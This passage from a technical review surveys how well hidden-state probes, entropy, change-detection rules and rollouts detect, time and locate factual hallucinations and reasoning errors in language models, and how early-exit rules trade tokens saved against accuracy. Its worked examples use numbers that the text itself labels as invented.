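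The table shows how well each method separated invented details from real ones in long answers. Recall is the share of invented details that the method catches when it also flags 10 percent of the real ones.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | Recall | Llama-3.3-70B: AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
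| Probe with LoRA | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes' advantage is clear in long answers but less so in short ones. On TriviaQA, plain entropy scored 0.94 for the 8B model, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. This is probably because a short answer leaves little to be uncertain about except the fact, while entropy in a long answer also reflects many harmless choices of wording.

These scores don't show at which token the probe fires. Obeso and colleagues score each name or date by its highest-scoring token. In their example "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but the probe gets full credit wherever in the phrase it fires. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show how much this can hide in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, which studies a different failure, where a model gets stuck repeating itself. When they kept only the highest-scoring token of each response,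 they lost almost all the warnings that came before the failure, but the AUROC stayed the same.

A probe built on one model could also detect invented details in another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. This suggests that the probe mostly detects how a model represents the text it reads, rather than a trace of the computation that produced the mistake. Such a signal requires at least some of the wrong words to have been written already.

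The labels limit how precisely anyone can interpret these results. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 81 percent of the errors but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. The practical results are also modest. At a 10 percent false alarm rate, a long answer with 50 correct names and dates would get about five false alarms. The researchers also tried stopping short answers whenever any token's score passed a threshold and replacing them with "I don't know". When this reduced errors meaningfully, it also removed about half of the correct answers.

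### How many tokens pass before an alarm

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) gives one of the few direct measurements of delay. Its monitor, which reads hidden states, crosses its alarm threshold within 1.2 tokens, on average, of the start of a factual error. It finds 68 percent of the tokens in invented names, and 72 percent of the tokens it flags are part of such a name. The delay means little without a matching rate of false alarms, because a monitor that fired at every token would have no delay.

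*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes this trade-off explicit with a theory that engineers use to detect faults in factories and sensor networks. In this theory, a monitor tracks a stream of measurements whose statistics change at an unknown moment, and it should detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms.

The change occurs at the onset, the first token that the annotators marked as hallucinated. Itkin also uses RAGTruth, where the next token after a supported one is hallucinated about 0.4 percent of the time. After a hallucinated token, the next is also hallucinated 91 percent of the time, so hallucinations last about 11 tokens on average.

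The false-alarm budget is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms. Itkin mainly uses a budget of 100, which is a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per token.

The monitor then needs a rule for combining evidence from successive tokens. The classic one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[p₁(X_t) / p₀(X_t)])

X_t is the set of measurements for token t. p₁ is how likely those measurements are for a hallucinated token, and p₀ is how likely they are for a correct one. The logarithm of p₁/p₀ is positive when the token looks more like a hallucination and negative when it looks more like correct text. The monitor keeps a running total of these values, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. With ideal measurements, a budget of 100 corresponds roughly to h = ln(100), or 4.6.

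Suppose a source document says that a museum opened in Paris in 2010, and a model summarises this as "It opened in Lyon last spring". The onset is "Lyon". The evidence values here are invented:

| Token | Evidence | Running total S | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | −1.0 | 0 | no |
| opened | +0.4 | 0.4 | no |
| in | −0.8 | 0 | no |
| Lyon | +2.6 | 2.6 | no |
| last | +0.9 | 3.5 | no |
| spring | +1.5 | 5.0 | yes |

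The alarm came two tokens after the onset. No single token's evidence reached 4.6, so a monitor that judged each token separately at that threshold would have raised no alarm. Without the return to zero, the total would have been −1.4 before "Lyon" and only 3.6 at the end, and the monitor would have missed the error.

The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on the delay. Let D be the average evidence that each hallucinated token supplies. The monitor needs ln(100) in total, so

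minimum average delay ≈ ln(100) / D = 4.6 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

Itkin estimated the 3.5-token figure from the data. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do better than this formula in the limit of a large false-alarm budget, so the bound is only a rough guide at a budget of 100. It also treats the evidence from each token as independent, although neighbouring tokens share some evidence. A different estimate of D gives 1.6 tokens.

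Real detectors were much slower. The delays below count only the onsets that each detector caught.

| Detector | Average delay (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so it can accumulate evidence even without CUSUM. In this table, every detector except the decision trees catches under a third of onsets, although Itkin writes that all of them do. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the text raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

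An 11-token delay is about as long as the average hallucination, so even when the fastest detector works, the reader has often already seen the whole false claim. (For an agent, a few tokens' delay may matter less, since a program runs a tool call only once it is complete.)

Most of the gap to the bound comes from weak evidence. The best network's score supplied only 0.78 units per hallucinated token instead of 3.5, which by the same formula implies a delay of at least 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of about two to the score's slow change from token to token, which the formula ignores. Replacing the linear classifier with a better judge of individual tokens shortened the delay by almost 13 tokens, while accumulating evidence over time shortened it by only about 4.5.

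Itkin also had the model write five alternative versions and checked whether they contradicted the original. This new source of evidence did not make the detector any faster.

The low share of onsets caught is hard to interpret because a detector will often fire before the hallucination starts. The texts average about 120 tokens, so a budget of 100 allows roughly one false alarm in every correct text. If false alarms came at random at this rate, one would already have occurred before an onset at token 70 about half the time. As De Negri and colleagues point out, Itkin gives no credit for alarms before the onset, so these cases count as misses.

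The results fit this explanation. When Itkin lowered the allowed rate of false alarms from one per 50 tokens to one per 200, the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 32 percent of onsets, up from 19 percent. A stricter detector can only catch more onsets if the looser one was firing too early. Some of those early alarms may have been useful warnings, but this scoring method can't distinguish them from accidental ones.

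None of these delays measures when the language model registers the error, because Itkin's detectors don't use hidden states. Their 33 measurements per token are text statistics, output probabilities, and signals from an entailment check, which tests whether one text follows from another. The bound of 1.3 tokens applies only to those measurements. Itkin suggests that hidden states might supply stronger evidence, which would lower the bound. It is unclear whether they would also reduce the actual delay, since the extra evidence from alternative versions did not reduce it.

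### Confident falsehoods

Entropy and surprise both stay low when a model confidently states a falsehood, as they did with the dropped carry in the earlier sum. A model that has learned that New Haven is the capital of Connecticut may give "New" a probability of 0.97, so neither number will look unusual.

Models can also be confidently wrong about facts they get right elsewhere. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as one from a child who wanted help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy.

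The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still fell on the "certain" side. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In the base version of Mistral-7B, about 20 percent of these wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20 percent had a probability of at least 0.9.

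The same questions tended to produce confident errors under two different introductions, so these cases are not just random noise. With Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap between the two sets of errors was 27 percent, measured by first-token probability, against about 4 percent for randomly chosen errors. But one of the introductions describes a student called Bob who only needs to pass a test and will "try his best". A model that plays Bob may give a wrong answer because it fits the character, and in that case its confidence is not a failure to register an error.

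Experiments by Sok and colleagues show why entropy often stays low after a wrong start. They started Llama-3.1 8B's answer to each question with every letter and digit in turn, and looked at the questions where the model's own first character was wrong. In 83 percent of these questions, the model continued more confidently from the right character than from the typical alternative. But it continued more confidently from the right character than from its own wrong one in only 40 percent, so in most cases it was at least as confident completing its own wrong answer as completing the right one.

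Obeso and colleagues' results on long answers suggest that hidden states may reveal some errors that entropy misses. Orgad and colleagues also found cases where a model's hidden states identify the right answer but the model often writes a wrong one. Preventing confident errors is still difficult. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that some methods of reducing errors work well on average but fail disproportionately on confident errors about facts the model could otherwise get right. Such cases made up 9 to 43 percent of the errors on known facts. Probes trained specifically on these cases beat the general methods by only 1 to 5 percent.

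Checking the output against a source document can catch errors that the model's own certainty doesn't reveal. In the museum example, an entailment check can flag "Lyon" because the document has "Paris", however confident the model was. This only works when the system has a source document and the document is correct.

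## Locating the error in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a wrong answer at the end may come from a minus sign the model dropped near the beginning. Researchers have been much better at predicting whether a trace will end in a wrong answer than at finding the step that caused it. One reason is that a probe can often predict a wrong answer just by detecting that the problem is hard. This doesn't help locate the error, because every step in the trace belongs to the same problem.

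### Predicting a wrong answer partway through

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again, so one trace may contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces into chunks that each end with such an answer. They trained a small network, or probe, to predict from the hidden state at the end of a chunk whether its answer was right. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics (MATH), 0.82 on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K still scored 0.80 on MATH, but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

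A probe trained on the paragraphs before the answer reached a peak accuracy of 79 percent on MATH. Its accuracy was 65 percent a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69 percent halfway through, and 74 percent when 95 percent of the way through. Much of the signal is therefore present early, and it strengthens just before the answer.

These early figures are hard to interpret. Most intermediate answers from strong reasoning models are right, so a probe that always predicted "right" could also have high accuracy. The text before a chunk may also contain earlier answers. If the model got 12 on its first attempt and is about to get 12 again, a probe applied at the start of the second attempt can classify the 12 already in the text.

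David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested for a signal even earlier in the trace. Qwen3-8B attempted 1,500 MATH problems with greedy decoding, and a linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline using entropy and length reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

Half of the problems came from the two easiest of the benchmark's five levels and half from the two hardest. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy half and 32.1 percent of the hard half. At those rates, a predictor given only the half each problem belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, though difficulty still varies within each half. David had only one greedy solution per problem, so he couldn't run the same-question comparison, in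 which Bulut's four-token probe fell to chance. Yuan and colleagues' first-step score also lacks that comparison and comes from only 89 cases.

The token limit is another problem. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached it. If most of these counted as wrong, they would make up most of the roughly 620 errors, and the probe would partly be predicting which solutions are long.

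### A stricter test of early prediction

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* documents several such traps in a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same layers several times on each token. On GSM8K, 60.6 percent of the model's answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were therefore unfinished solutions.

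An earlier version of the study also included a claim that correctness could be predicted before the answer, from all the text up to the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER". But in 56 percent of answers on a logic task, the correct conclusion had already appeared before that line. The new test uses only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and it excludes any response in which a detector finds an answer within those tokens. This left 412 held-out responses, 45 of them wrong. The detector and thresholds were set before any data existed.

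| What the predictor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Word statistics of the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| The 48 tokens, read by a small fine-tuned language model | 0.770 |

In the first and fourth rows, hidden states appear far more informative than anything visible outside the model, but most of that advantage disappears in the other rows. However, the last row's result depends on how the study judged responses with more than one final answer. When it used the first answer instead of the last, the small language model fell to 0.523 and the hidden-state probe rose to 0.777.

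A second set of 1,164 harder questions tested the effect of difficulty directly. Token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question scored 0.681, and hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the other features raised their score by 0.053 to 0.734, but the 95 percent interval for that gain just includes zero.

Question difficulty can't explain the probe's 74 percent success on same-question pairs, mentioned earlier, but that success depends on which response reaches its answer first. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly in 76 percent of those where the wrong response answered first and in 52 percent of the others. It may be detecting signs that the model is about to answer too soon, rather than a mistake in its logic. On GSM8K, the same comparison gave 53 percent, which is compatible with chance.

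Some signals of an error appear only late in a trace. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a reasoning model's hidden states change from one token to the next. The states changed more in correct runs than in wrong ones, but the difference was mostly near the end of generation, when the model may already have written its answer.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on whole traces, with 144,000 from each of two Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. At the last step, a probe predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks its work, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77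 for the larger. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had decided beforehand to require as evidence that it used information from the hidden states.

### What counts as the wrong step

Suppose a model drops a minus sign in step 4 of a geometry problem and finds in step 7 that a length is negative. The model made the error in step 4, but it became visible only in step 7. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a checker looking for the first suspicious step can therefore choose the wrong one.

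Step 4 is the error onset, but the model may commit to the error later or not at all, since the negative length could prompt it to go back and fix the sign.

Subhnil and colleagues look for the point of commitment. They divide each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and define the value of a prefix (the problem plus the steps so far) as the probability that a continuation from there ends correctly. They estimate this value with rollouts:

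estimated V_t = (rollouts from step t that end correctly) / (all rollouts from step t)

A low value at one step doesn't prove that the trace is lost, since the model may recover. They therefore also compute the best value still to come in that trace:

V*_t = the largest V_u over all steps u ≥ t

The unrecoverable step is the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. With eight rollouts, this means none succeeded at that step or at any later step tested. With 16 rollouts, the threshold allows one success.

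### A sign error, step by step

Take a long problem that at one point requires solving x − 2(x − 5) = 3. The correct expansion is x − 2x + 10 = 3, which gives x = 7. In this trace the model writes −10 instead of +10 and gets x = −13. The rollout counts are invented:

| Step | What the model writes | Successful rollouts | Estimated V_t | V*_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
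| 1 | Sets up the equation | 10 of 16 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Tries a substitution that doesn't help | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Drops it and returns to the equation | 5 of 16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Expands the bracket with −10 | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | Solves for x | 0 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Uses x = −13 in the rest of the problem | 0 of 16 | 0 | 0 |

The unrecoverable step is step 4. Step 2 has the same success rate, but it doesn't count because the trace recovered at step 3.

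A live monitor at step 2 can't determine whether the model will later recover from the substitution. In another continuation from the same point, the model might keep the substitution and never recover, which would make step 2 the unrecoverable step. A probe applied only up to that point gets the same hidden states in both cases, so it can't label both correctly.

Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. A function of the prefix can recover V*_t exactly only if V*_t has no variance once the prefix is fixed:

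Var(V*_t | prefix) = 0

This condition can hold even when the outcome is uncertain. If the chance of success stays even until the model samples the final answer, V*_t is 0.5 on every continuation up to that point. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how much V*_t varies in real traces, so the size of this obstacle is unknown. A probe may still estimate the average of V*_t.

The current value V_t avoids the problem because the prefix determines it, and it is arguably more useful to a monitor that has to decide whether to intervene now. But estimating it from hidden states was also difficult. For the 4B model, a probe trained on rollout rates was off by 0.12 on average, while always guessing zero would have been off by 0.10. The true rates were mostly low, which favors guessing zero on this measure, but the probe still did not recover accurate values.

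### Three kinds of failure

The same definition divides wrong traces into three groups. In a capability gap, V* is at most 0.1 before the model writes anything. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, so another attempt from any tested point might still have worked. The remaining traces, like the one with the sign error, become unrecoverable partway through and are called single-step failures here.

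The last two columns show the share of each group that the probe missed, meaning that its estimated chance of a correct answer was still 50 percent or more at the final step.

| Failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

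The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. Only 17 percent of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of success below one half. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but cause more false alarms.

More surprisingly, the probe missed many more single-step failures than near misses. For the 8B model, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for difficulty, trace length, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success. For the 4B model, the gap shrank to 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest meaningful effect.

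How a probe ranks single-step failures against near misses depends on how it was trained, so the first probe's ranking does not show that the hidden states themselves reflect more confidence after a single fatal step. The researchers trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but labeled the wrong traces with rollout rates instead of only the final outcome. Given a random single-step failure and a random near miss from the 8B model, the first probe rated the single-step failure as more likely to be correct 76 percent of the time, and the second did so 40 percent of the time. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the change in ranking.

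### Searching for the unrecoverable step

The unrecoverable step usually comes late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75 percent for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that looks only at the length of the trace. For a trace with L steps, it predicts

step = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and ten steps, it always picks step 7. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the target.

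A probe for the 4B model was trained specifically to locate the unrecoverable step. It received the whole finished trace as input, so the limit on prefixes doesn't apply. It was correct on an average of 46.3 percent of 2,289 held-out traces, compared with 46.9 percent for the length rule, and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. A different probe, the only one tested on the 8B model, scored 43 percent, compared with 50 percent for the rule.

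On about a third of the traces, either the pointing probe or the rule was correct but not both, so the probe was not just copying the rule. An average of five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, but did not clearly beat it under another. Hidden states may therefore contain some information about the error's location that these probes extract poorly.

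Faults in the data may also have hidden it. Because of an indexing error, the researchers read each hidden state up to 512 tokens before the intended position, and for about half of the traces the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy. If a continuation has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, eight independent rollouts will all fail 17 percent of the time, making the step look unrecoverable. Labels from eight rollouts matched those from a deeper search only 64 percent of the time, and labels from 16 rollouts matched 75 percent of the time. Subhnil and colleagues think that label noise matters more than the indexing error. Each rollout also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so some "unrecoverable" steps may just have had too much work left to finish within it.

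Rollouts can find the step without a probe. A search that tested every second step and then narrowed the interval came within two steps of the target in 80 percent of cases. That figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same rollout results that defined the target. The search also tested 6.6 prefixes per trace with at least four rollouts each, or more than 26 extra continuations, which is a lot of computation for a monitor that has to run all the time.

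### Entropy at the first invalid step

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, report a clearer signal and a very different location for errors. They collected competition mathematics traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and split them at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged each segment, and people checked its judgments. More than 85 percent of the errors began in the first 30 percent of the trace. Average entropy rose sharply in the segment where the error began and remained higher in invalid segments than in valid ones.

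The two studies may both be right, since they measure different events. A model can make its first invalid step early and lose its last realistic chance of recovery much later. Measuring position relative to trace length also exaggerates the gap between their results, because wrong traces run on for many segments after the error, as Zhu and colleagues found. An error in segment 15 is 30 percent of the way through a 50-segment trace but 75 percent of the way through a 20-segment one.

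Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before each error. In just over 20 percent of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the step after that segment probably mattered. Many of the other failures may have been capability gaps, where the labelled error is real but removing it would not have been enough for the model to reach the right answer.

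An average rise in entropy at errors doesn't show how well entropy would work as an alarm. Entropy also rises when a model starts a new line of thought, which is probably common where errors begin. A fair test would compare errors with valid segments at similar points in a trace. Subhnil and colleagues made this comparison for their own probe. For the 8B model, the probe's predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the unrecoverable step than elsewhere in the trace, but only 0.5 points lower than at other steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, no difference remained after matching for position.

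The method that Zhu and colleagues built on their finding gives indirect support. When a segment starts with unusually high entropy for that trace, the method tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 51.3 to 59.8 percent. But the method also ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" when little of its token budget is left. Without that rule, accuracy was 53.0 percent, so the entropy trigger alone added only 1.7 points.

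Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the first invalid step by tracking how hidden states change from one step to the next. They propose that these changes follow a regular pattern during correct reasoning and depart from it suddenly at the first error. Their strongest detector uses step-by-step correctness labels to define the regular pattern, so it can't be used on an unlabeled trace. A second detector needs no labels and beat the probe and entropy baselines on data like its training data, but it failed on other models and datasets. It also reads the trace in both directions, so its score for a step can depend on later steps. It may therefore locate an error accurately without showing that the model's hidden states registered the error at that step.

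### How averaging blurs the timing

Many of these studies average hidden states over several tokens before applying a probe, which can change when a signal seems to appear. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) give an unusually clear example in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They planted wrong results in the earlier turns of arithmetic problems, for instance by multiplying a number by ten or changing its unit, and trained probes at every layer of several small models to tell the altered prompts from clean ones.

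With the last token's hidden state, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 at layer 0, rose by about 0.4 after the first layer, and peaked above 0.98 deeper in the network. With hidden states averaged over all tokens, it was already about 0.91 at layer 0.

Layer 0 contains only the initial vector for each token, before any layer has combined information across the text, so the model can't have registered a contradiction there. The average scores well because it includes the vectors of the planted numbers and units, some of which are recognisably odd. Even the jump at the first layer may partly reflect attention copying that information to the last token, though the probes also detected kinds of error that were missing from their training data.

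Averaging also blurs timing across the text. A linear probe's score for an average of hidden states (before conversion to a probability) is just the average of its scores for the individual tokens:

w · (h_1 + … + h_t)/t = (w · h_1 + … + w · h_t)/t

Suppose a probe's score is 0 before an error at token 20 and 1 from then on. The single-token score crosses a threshold of 0.5 immediately, but the running average is only 0.05 at token 20 and doesn't reach 0.5 until token 38, so the signal seems to arrive 18 tokens late. If the error instead produces a score of 10 at token 20 and 0 everywhere else, the average is still 0.25 at token 40, 20 tokens after the spike. Goel and colleagues plotted this kind of running average and found that, after the planted error, it stayed above the alarm threshold for the rest of the text.

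The earlier results average over spans of tokens, which limits how precisely they can show when an error registers. The looped-model probe averages over the prompt and the first 48 tokens, so it can't show where in that stretch the signal arises, and much of the signal may come from the question. Alvarez and Baheri average over each step, and Zhu and colleagues average entropy over each segment, so neither result identifies the token at which an error registers.

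Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted errors almost perfectly but scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting which of those errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. The prediction result probably rests on few cases, because most of the models solved less than a third of even the clean problems. But it fits the rest of the evidence on reasoning traces, since an error that is easy to see in the text may not be the one that determines the answer.

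## Ending the reasoning early

A program running a reasoning model can cut the reasoning trace short and make the model answer from what it has written so far. It can also skip the network's last layers and take the next token from a middle layer. Engineers call both techniques early exit and use them mainly to save computation. Cutting a trace at many points also shows the point in the text where the answer stops changing, and reading middle layers shows when a prediction forms within one forward pass.

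### Forcing a trial answer

To cut a trace short, the program pauses the model at a boundary, such as the end of a sentence or a blank line. It appends the marker that ends the reasoning, or a phrase such as "The final answer is", and the model writes a trial answer. The program then evaluates that answer, for example by measuring its entropy or checking whether it matches earlier trial answers. If the result meets a stopping rule, the trial answer becomes the final one. Otherwise, the program deletes it and the model continues reasoning.

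In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning give a trial answer after every sentence, and looked for the point after which that answer never changed. On Natural Questions, the answer had most often settled before the model wrote any reasoning. It most often settled about 80 percent of the way through the reasoning on grade-school and competition mathematics, and about 90 percent of the way through on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a hard mathematics contest (AIME).

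Other studies give earlier figures, partly because they measure when an answer first appears. In *DyCon* (2026), the correct answer first appears at a median of 33 percent of the way through the trace for one model and 43 percent for another. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens, depending on the model, come after the trial answer first matches the final one. But a model can drop an answer and later return to it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three short-lived changes of answer per trace on multiple-choice and numeric tasks, so an answer often first appears before it has settled.

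### When to stop

Zhang and colleagues tested an exit rule that uses the answers the model writes on its own partway through, so it doesn't need forced answers. The rule stops the reasoning at the first answer their correctness probe scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an 8-billion-parameter model kept its full accuracy on MATH and used 19 percent fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4 percent accuracy, while always stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5 percent for a similar number of tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a probe that predicts the answer option directly. On multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), stopping at 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of tokens and kept 97 percent of the original performance.

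HALT-CoT, as David summarises it, stops reasoning when the entropy over possible answers falls below a threshold. It uses 15 to 30 percent fewer tokens on GSM8K and stays within about 0.4 points of the accuracy of full reasoning. Entropy sometimes dips briefly while the model is still uncertain, so a single low reading can be misleading. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats stopping as a change-detection problem, much as Itkin did for hallucinations.

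Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, don't generate a trial answer at all. After each paragraph they append the marker that ends the reasoning and compute the entropy H of the next token, which takes one forward pass. They keep a running mean M and a running variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

With α = 0.2, these reflect roughly the last five checkpoints. The model stops reasoning when V falls below a threshold, which happens once the entropy has stopped changing, even if it is still high. A model stuck at even odds between two answers has a constant entropy of 0.69, so this rule would eventually stop it.

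On many GPQA questions that the models couldn't solve, the entropy never settled and the models used their whole token budget. Failure to settle may therefore itself be a warning of error. Wang and colleagues' main GPQA results leave out the questions that the model never learned to answer reliably, so they provide little evidence about errors.

Liu and Wang's simplest rule ends the reasoning after ten identical trial answers in a row. They also trained a small recurrent network, without labels showing which answers are right, to predict from hidden states when the answer has stopped changing.

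PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues, also checks the reasoning itself. A small separate model compares each step with the one before it and flags steps that mostly repeat it. PUMA forces a trial answer only after a step is flagged, and that answer must have a confidence above 0.98 and stay the same at the next flagged step. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities. A fallback rule with a weaker confidence requirement ends long stretches of repetition.

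| Rule | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy, full reasoning → early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score above 0.85 | MATH, 8B model | 24% | 88.6% → 88.2% |
| Low variance of answer entropy | MATH-500 and AIME 2025, several models | 12–22% | no loss |
| Ten identical answers | Natural Questions, QwQ-32B | 45% | 41.6% → 43.0% |
| Ten identical answers | MATH-500, QwQ-32B | 77% | 98% → 59% |
| Trained recurrent network | MATH-500, QwQ-32B | 32% | 98% → 93% |
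| PUMA | Five benchmarks, 7B model | 36% | 58.0% → 60.2% |

The tests differ too much to rank the rules, but the two rows for ten identical answers can be compared. That rule works when the model can answer from memory and fails when it has to work the answer out. While a model is working on one part of a long problem, its forced guess at the final answer can easily stay the same for ten sentences. When Min and colleagues ran the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy over their five benchmarks fell from 81.7 to 23.2 percent.

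PUMA's gain in accuracy is doubtful. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, and two of the five, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. If every question counts equally, the gain of 2.2 points becomes a loss of about 0.8.

Generating trial answers also uses tokens. DEER, an earlier method that stops the reasoning when a trial answer's confidence passes a threshold, made one model generate about four times as many tokens on GPQA as it did with full reasoning.

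### Two settled answers, one of them wrong

Take the equation from the earlier sign-error example, x − 2(x − 5) = 3. The right answer is 7, and the sign error gives −13. A program forces a trial answer at five checkpoints in each of two traces. The probabilities are invented:

| Checkpoint | Trace A: 7 | Trace A: −13 | Trace B: 7 | Trace B: −13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
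| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Suppose the program stops when the same answer has led at three checkpoints in a row and has a probability of at least 0.9. Both traces stop at checkpoint 3, trace A with 7 and trace B with the wrong answer, −13. The wrong answer looks slightly safer by both probability (0.95 against 0.92) and entropy (0.23 against 0.33, treating all other answers as one).

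Suppose that trace B, if left alone, substitutes −13 into the equation after checkpoint 5. The left side comes to 23 instead of 3, and the model finds the sign error. Stopping at checkpoint 3 would then replace a right final answer with a wrong one. Waiting for five identical answers wouldn't have helped, since −13 is the leading answer at all five checkpoints. If the model never makes that check, the final answer is wrong either way, and stopping early only saves tokens.

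A stable trial answer is therefore at best evidence that the model has committed to that answer. In trace B it isn't evidence of commitment, because continuations can still reach 7. A correctness probe could in principle distinguish the two traces, but Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed most failures of this kind.

### How often more reasoning fixes or spoils an answer

Whether early exit helps or hurts accuracy depends on the balance between two events:

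accuracy change = P(right when stopped, wrong at the end) − P(wrong when stopped, right at the end)

Here "at the end" means the end of the full trace. The first term covers correct answers that more reasoning would have made wrong, and the second covers wrong answers that it would have corrected.

Min and colleagues tested two common rules for ending the reasoning early. They took full traces from five models on five benchmarks, forced an answer after every step, and found where each rule would first have stopped. A rule requiring confidence above 0.95 would have stopped on a wrong answer 44 percent of the time, and a rule requiring three identical answers would have done so 64 percent of the time. The full trace ended with the right answer in 42 percent of these wrong stops under the confidence rule and 55 percent under the agreement rule. So the confidence rule would have lost a right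 final answer in roughly one stop in five, and the agreement rule in roughly one in three. In a further test on a 7-billion-parameter model, no threshold setting was both safe and efficient.

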